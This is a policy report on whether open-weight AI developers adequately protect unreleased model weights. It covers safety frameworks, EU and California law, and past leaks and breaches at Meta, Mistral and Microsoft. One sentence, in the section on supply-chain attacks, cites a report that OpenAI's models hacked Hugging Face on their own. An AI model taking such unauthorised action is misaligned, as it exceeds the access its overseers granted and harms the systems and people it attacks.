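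Google's framework says most about strength, since it assigns levels based on RAND's to specific capabilities. These are recommendations, and Google allows itself exceptions.

Z.ai co-wrote the 2026 risk management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. That is more public work than most open-weight developers have done, but we found no specific promise from Z.ai about guarding an unreleased model. Mistral has signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which contains detailed security rules.

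| Developer | Promise to protect unreleased weights | RAND level or attacker named | Applies before release | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, for high-risk and critical-risk models | No level; only "internal and external threat actors" | Yes, once Meta has rated the model | Partly, through reports on released models |
| Google | Yes, as recommendations | Yes, levels 2+ to 4 | Yes, based on capability | Partly; the goals are public but the exact measures are not |
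| OpenAI | Yes, for models above its danger thresholds | Nothing found | Yes, during development | Nothing found |
| NVIDIA | Yes, for frontier-level models | Nothing found | Yes | Nothing found |
| Mistral | Only through the EU Code | The Code requires it to name attackers | Yes, under the Code | The EU's AI Office can |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

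"Nothing found" refers to public promises. A company may have strict internal rules it doesn't publish, or may break a promise it has published.

### How independent reviewers scored the promises

METR compared twelve frameworks and found promises about weight security in all but that of the South Korean company Naver. It recorded only whether each element was present, so a single vague sentence could count the same as a detailed plan.

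In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the French nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure the quality of the same twelve companies' frameworks. Its researchers compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and reasons for each score.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving new technical problems.

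Security belongs to the part of the assessment called risk treatment:

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk treatment, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |

The 21% score measures what companies promised in writing, not how well they protect their weights, so a company with excellent security and a short framework would score badly. The score also covers more than security, because risk treatment includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe.

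The study's most useful test for a withheld model is whether a framework pairs a measurable danger with a measurable protection. Meta's April 2026 framework, published after the study, makes only the danger measurable. It sets a score on hacking tests that triggers closer examination, but Meta promises only "heightened" controls for the weights, so an outsider could tell that the rule applied but not whether Meta had followed it.

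SaferAI's reviewers also found that companies often keep the final decision for themselves, with phrases such as "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Such flexibility is defensible when nobody knows exactly which protections will work, but harder to defend when the company that pays for a protection also decides whether it is needed, with no independent check.

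### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to provide adequate cybersecurity for any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", and for the model's physical infrastructure. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and the European Commission can designate models that took fewer.

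Article 53 of the Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork. Constantin explains that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A withheld model would not qualify anyway, because its weights are not public.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes what adequate security involves. Signing it is optional. Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed, but Meta refused (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta must still obey the Act, but it can propose its own way to comply.

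The Code requires a developer to state which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code doesn't use RAND's levels, but this requirement is close to RAND's OC3, which covers criminal gangs and insiders. The developer must also consider other attackers it expects, given what the model can do.

The Code then lists protections for unreleased weights, many of which resemble RAND's:

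| Protection in the Code | Closest match in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A register of every device and place that stores the weights | Tracking copies, SL2 |
| At least 256-bit encryption | SL2 |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Blocking or finding improper copies, SL2 |
| Interfaces that make exfiltration harder, for example by limiting output | SL3 |
| Background checks on people who could access the weights | SL3 |
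| Regular review of who has access, at least every six months | Renewal of access permissions, SL3 |

The Code sets no numerical limit on how many people may have access or how much data may leave. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and may phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. Following the list alone would meet much of what SL2 requires but only some of what SL3 requires.

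### How the Code treats published weights

The Code's security duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. An open-weight developer must therefore protect a model it intends to publish until the day of release, and must continue protecting it if it withholds the model. This rule is sensible because it requires protection even before the developer discovers that the model is dangerous.

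The other rule exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, and it rightly excludes closed models from the comparison. The exemption is consistent with RAND's advice to consider whether comparable capabilities are already available.

The exemption is risky if "capabilities" means overall ability. Suppose a developer withholds a specialised model that is unusually good at designing pathogens but worse than a public model at most other tasks. Its general test scores could make it appear exempt, even though no public model poses the same danger. The developer should compare the model with public ones on the ability that led it to withhold the model.

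The exemption could also end the duty before the developer publishes or deletes the model. If a rival releases the weights of a better model, a signatory may stop applying the Code's security measures to its own. A developer with a three-month lead might therefore have to apply them for only three months.

### Does a shelved model count in Europe?

The AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so its security duty clearly applies if a developer sells access to a withheld model in Europe. The duty probably doesn't apply to a model that the developer stores and never offers to anyone, because the Act doesn't cover research and development before a model reaches the market.

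The Act might cover some internal uses of a model. Its preamble suggests that a model can count as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product to others. A developer that used a withheld model to write its commercial software might be covered, while one that used it only for safety research probably would not be. This is an interpretation, and a court might disagree.

While a developer plans to publish a model in Europe, the Code's duties cover its training as well. If the developer then finds the model too dangerous and shelves it, the legal duty may weaken just when theft would matter most. A careful signatory would keep the protections in place anyway.

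The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, according to Kitson. A developer with $2 billion in yearly turnover could therefore be fined up to $60 million. That is within the $40–94 million estimated here as the cost of a year of SL3 for a company with 3,000 staff.

### California's rule on unreleased weights

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, expressly covers unreleased weights. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for preventing people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring those weights without permission. It must also implement and comply with the framework, according to the text of the law quoted by METR.

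The duty under California's law doesn't depend on putting the model on the market, so it covers a shelved model as well as one offered as a service. That makes the law a better fit for withheld models than Europe's, but it sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply by describing modest protections and then applying them. The developer may also remove details from the published description to protect its security or trade secrets.

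The main effect is to make voluntary promises enforceable. If Meta uses its safety framework to comply, breaking its promise of "heightened access controls" for a high-risk model could violate the law. For a critical-risk model, Meta could then try to use the words "commercially practicable" as a legal defence.

Enforcement may be weak. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while a year of SL3 would cost the larger developer at least 40 times as much. SaferAI's reviewers also note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law might encourage vague promises, since it is easier to show that a developer has missed a RAND level it named than that its security is not "appropriate".

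California requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury. By then it would usually be too late to warn the people at risk. Signatories of the European Code must send a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights.

### Which developers are too small for these laws?

California requires companies to publish a framework only if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Many open-weight developers may fall below one of these limits because they design models to be cheap to train and run.

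Muse Spark Open shows how far below the limit a capable model might be. With its 42 billion active parameters, and the same rule of thumb as in the estimate of its training cost, the main training run would reach the European threshold only after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 40 trillion tokens.

Reaching California's threshold would take ten times as many, or about 400 trillion. Later training, which California also counts, would lower these figures, but a developer could probably still train a model of this design without coming near that threshold.

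Meta's own framework uses the same figure of 10²⁶, but it also counts a model as frontier AI if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models. The capability test is a better rule for deciding which weights to protect, since a thief cares about what a model can do rather than how much computing power went into it. Lawmakers may still prefer a computing threshold because it is easier to verify before the model is tested.

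### The American testing scheme

At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 and a voluntary testing scheme of August 2026 add no security requirements for a withheld model. The scheme reportedly excludes open-weight models.

Excluding models that developers plan to publish makes some sense if the aim is to control access, because the government cannot recall a model after publication. But a developer can still change its mind during testing before publication, so an exclusion based on its original plan would miss the models that most need outside review.

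A model that its developer withholds no longer has open weights, so the scheme's organisers should treat it like any other closed model. A developer that takes part should give the testers access through a restricted interface or on the developer's own machines, rather than send them a copy.

### What the rules would require of one withheld model

If a developer plans to publish a model but withholds it after finding that it could help people make biological weapons, the developer's legal duties depend on what the developer does next.

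| Rule | Model stored and unused | Model used inside the company | Model sold as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Probably nothing | Adequate security in some cases | Adequate security, if sold in the EU |
| EU Code, for companies that signed it | Probably nothing | Named attackers and listed protections, where the Act applies | Named attackers and listed protections, if sold in the EU |
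| California's SB 53, for the largest developers and models | The developer's own published rules | The developer's own published rules | The developer's own published rules |
| US testing scheme | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

None of these rules requires SL3, the level this model would need. A signatory of the European Code that sold access to the model would come closest to facing that requirement.

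A developer with 200 staff and modest revenue could store the model without any specific duty under these rules to protect its weights. It would have to follow Europe's rules if it sold access to the model there and the model posed systemic risk. The law therefore requires less security for a withheld model, which earns nothing, than for one whose customers help pay for security.

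## What does public evidence show about their actual security?

Public evidence doesn't show that any open-weight developer meets SL3, or even all of SL2. Meta and Mistral each lost control of weights they had shared with selected outsiders. No one has reported a break-in, and each leak appears to have come from someone with legitimate access to a copy.

### LLaMA leaks from an approved recipient

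In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to researchers it approved, and sent each one a download link. Within days someone shared the full set of weights on 4chan as a torrent. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a researcher compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found them identical.

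Shawn Presser, an AI engineer who posts as shawwn, described first-hand what happened next. While downloading the torrent, Presser noticed that the leaker had accidentally included the original link, which still worked for anyone who had it. Presser used it to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second, then told others about it. Meta shut off the link within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a complete copy online elsewhere.

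At that speed, the largest model, which is 130 gigabytes (GB), would take about ten minutes to download. Over RAND's example of a limited connection, which carries 400 kilobytes an hour, a tenth of the model would take almost four years.

Presser doubted the leaker worked for Meta and assumed Meta could identify the recipient from the link. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a Meta spokesperson who did not deny the leak and defended how the company shared models with researchers. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice for Presser's download tool, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories. The takedown made the model harder to find but did not recover the copies people already had.

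Two US senators called Meta's protections "seemingly minimal" in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or in a restricted environment.

Requiring a login with a physical security key, an SL2 measure, would have helped a little. Presser could not have used somebody else's link, but the approved recipient would still have had the files. SL3 would have prevented the leak by barring third parties from the weights. Outside researchers would then have used the model through an interface that Meta controlled, much as the senators suggested.

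### Mistral's customer leaks a copy

On 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried the model suspected it came from Mistral. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

The leaked file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 so that a few customers could start work quickly. Mensch said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". He apparently left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", rather than demanding a takedown.

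A watermark can help a developer identify whose copy leaked, but it cannot undo the leak. SL2 would not have prevented this leak either, because it does not cover insiders, and a customer's employee with legitimate access to the weights is much like an insider. Under SL3, the customer would not have had a copy to leak.

RAND cites these as one clear and one arguable leak of a leading model. It does not say which is which, but Mistral's seems to be the arguable one, since Mensch described the model as old.

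Meta and Mistral had both chosen to give out copies, and neither treated its model as too dangerous to share. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how either company would guard a model it wanted to keep secret. But they show that a developer can lose control of a model without a break-in if it keeps sharing early copies with researchers and customers.

### Microsoft exposes private files while publishing models

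In 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft had exposed 38 terabytes of private data while sharing open-source image-recognition models on GitHub. Their page linked to Microsoft's cloud storage, and the link gave access to the whole storage account instead of only the public files.

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the account also held backups of two employees' computers, including passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let anyone change or delete files, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models that other people were downloading. The link first appeared in July 2020, and Microsoft disabled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

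The exposure was accidental, and no theft of weights is known. Microsoft said it had exposed no customer data, according to Fortune (2023). iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed* reports that Microsoft's scanning system had detected the link earlier, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive.

SL2 calls for monitoring system configurations to catch this kind of mistake. Microsoft's case shows that monitoring is not enough if nobody acts on the results. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for public files, so that a faulty link can expose only what is already public. This should be especially useful to open-weight developers, because their staff could make the same mistake with every release.

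### Security problems at Meta and Mistral in 2026

Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, acts for its users through their email, calendars and other accounts. Each user's agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep it separate from Meta's systems. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws in the weeks before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary user break out of the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases.

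Meta's security teams began several weeks of urgent repairs on 27 August, and Muse launched 11 days later, while they were still under way. A source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. The source is anonymous, but internal posts that Koebler saw confirm the repair effort. In Meta's favour, its own engineers found these flaws before the public could use Muse.

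Koebler does not report that anyone exploited the flaws or that the databases contained weights, so this was not a known theft of weights either. SL3 forbids running less secure software on the machines that hold the weights, a rule that would limit the damage from a similar flaw.

Hackers tampered with TanStack, a third-party software package, and in May 2026 the attack spread to a Mistral developer's device. Mistral (2026) reported that an automated worm then led to the publication of altered versions of Mistral's own packages. One of them collected passwords and keys from the computers of people who used it. The altered packages stayed online for about three hours, and Mistral said the attack did not affect its infrastructure.

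A hacking group called TeamPCP then offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for sale at around $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes them as 5 GB of internal code for training, testing and delivering models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* cautions that no public evidence had yet confirmed the files were genuine. If they were, the hackers took some of Mistral's know-how, but there is no sign they took weights.

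SL3 requires developers to keep an inventory of outside software and to hold suppliers to the same security standard as themselves. That reduces the risk from tampered packages, but developers should still assume that some will get through, and so should keep ordinary work devices away from the weights. They should also avoid storing an unreleased model on a public hosting site, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, according to *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026).

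### Which of RAND's measures has Meta documented?

Meta is easier to assess than most open-weight developers because its safety report for the first Muse Spark has a section on weight security. The table compares that section and Meta's other public statements with ten of RAND's measures. "Documented" means that Meta or a journalist has publicly described the measure, not that an outsider has confirmed it works.

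| RAND's measure | Level | Public evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track copies of the weights | SL2 | Documented | Central inventory and a process for finding unregistered copies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | SL2 | Documented | Up to $300,000 for breaking out of Muse's virtual machine |
| Log every sensitive use of the weights | SL2 | Partly documented | Continuous monitoring, but no description of the logs |
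| Keep weights on servers and encrypt them | SL2 | No public evidence | Not among the practices Meta lists |
| Have outsiders review security | SL2 | No public evidence | No published review that covers weights |
| Strictly control access, with approval by two people | SL3 | Partly documented | Limits on who can read or change weights, but no numbers or two-person rule |
| Run an insider-threat programme | SL3 | Partly documented | Meta considers internal attackers but does not describe staff screening |
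| Use interfaces that make copying difficult | SL3 | No public evidence | Not among the practices Meta lists |
| Hire elite outside testers to attack the system | SL3 | No public evidence | No published test of weight security |
| Build two independent security layers | SL3 | No public evidence | Not among the practices Meta lists |

Meta very likely encrypts its weights, as a large technology company normally would, but outsiders can't check. The gaps at SL3 matter more, because Meta has not said that it uses restricted interfaces or two-person approval, the controls that stop a trusted employee from copying the weights.

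The reward for reporting flaws is the highest on Meta's list. The description Koebler quotes covers production services and internal networks but does not mention model weights, so it is unclear how Meta would classify a flaw that exposed them.

Security certificates would add only a little evidence about how well these developers protect their weights. Many technology companies have an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how a company manages security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines its controls. The company helps decide which systems the auditor examines, so a certificate for a cloud service may not cover the machines used for training. No open-weight developer is known to have published an audit that tests whether someone could steal its weights. Meta's safety framework names a senior person responsible for security, which makes it clearer whom to hold accountable but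 doesn't show what protections are in place.

The lack of evidence matters most for Muse Wonder, which Meta has kept closed. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reaches Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta rated the risk with safeguards as moderate or lower, but a thief could remove the safeguards. If the model could help people make biological weapons, it would need SL3. When Pogorelec wrote in mid-October, Meta had promised a full safety report but had not published it.

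### Transparency at other developers

Mistral published its account of the May attack within a day and updated it during the investigation. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes incident reporting, so this is some positive evidence. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not known to have described how they protect unreleased weights.

These companies also disclose little about other subjects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their data, computing, models and users. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also publish open models, averaged 81. Mistral was in the lowest group, which averaged 15. Meta's score had halved since 2024 and Mistral's had fallen by more than two-thirds, although the index had also changed many of its questions.

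A company can publish model weights and still be secretive about other things. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that open-weight developers outscored closed ones on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half. The index does not measure security, and a secretive company may guard its weights well, but a low score means outsiders have less information to judge whether it does.

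### How do closed developers compare?

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a personal estimate that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while others were at a much lower level. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which SL2 forbids.

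The estimate roughly matches the later *Financial Times* report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. But the estimate is informal, is more than a year old and covers only closed models. Thiergart acknowledged that the labs had not publicly stated their levels.

Open-weight developers have had fewer secrets to protect, so they are plausibly further behind than closed labs on measures that only a company with secret weights needs, such as interfaces that prevent copying. A similar gap in general security is less plausible, because Meta and Alibaba have a lot of customer data to protect and may have stronger basic defences than a small closed lab.

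Closed developers have had similar incidents. Memeburn's *OpenAI code security issue* reports that in 2026 hackers used a popular open-source tool to reach two OpenAI employees' devices and steal some internal credentials. In April, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the security chief of another company, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

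Like Meta with LLaMA, Anthropic had to rely on many outsiders. But the reports on Mythos concern access to the model, not possession of its weights. A developer can cut off a user's access, but Meta could not take back the LLaMA files.

### Why a clean record proves little

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the files. A thief who wanted to use a model quietly would not post them, and the developer might never notice the theft. RAND's experts said that most top-tier state attacks never become public.

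A simple calculation shows how little an outsider can learn from the absence of known thefts. Suppose a developer with weak security has a 20% chance of losing its weights each year, one with strong security has a 2% chance, and a quarter of thefts become public. These figures are invented. The yearly chance of a publicly known theft is then 5% for the weak developer and 0.5% for the strong one. If an outsider starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be weak or strong, then after three years without a known theft the chance that it is weak is

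0.95³ ÷ (0.95³ + 0.995³) ≈ 47%.

Three quiet years have lowered the outsider's estimate by only three percentage points.

Known incidents are also a poor basis for ranking companies. A flaw at Meta is more likely to be reported than the same flaw at a small developer, and a company that looks harder for flaws will find more of them. Meta could therefore appear less secure than a competitor whose security nobody examines, inside or outside the company.

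A detailed description of a company's defences could help an attacker, and RAND accepts that companies have information they cannot responsibly share. But it warns against leaving the matter entirely to each company's own security team when a theft could harm the public. A developer could ease this conflict by letting outside testers publish a short statement of which class of attacker they imitated, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights, without explaining how.

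Until a developer publishes something like that, public evidence shows only that Meta has described some of the measures in SL2 and a few of those in SL3, and that Mistral reports at least some incidents. The evidence gathered here is too thin to estimate the security of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.
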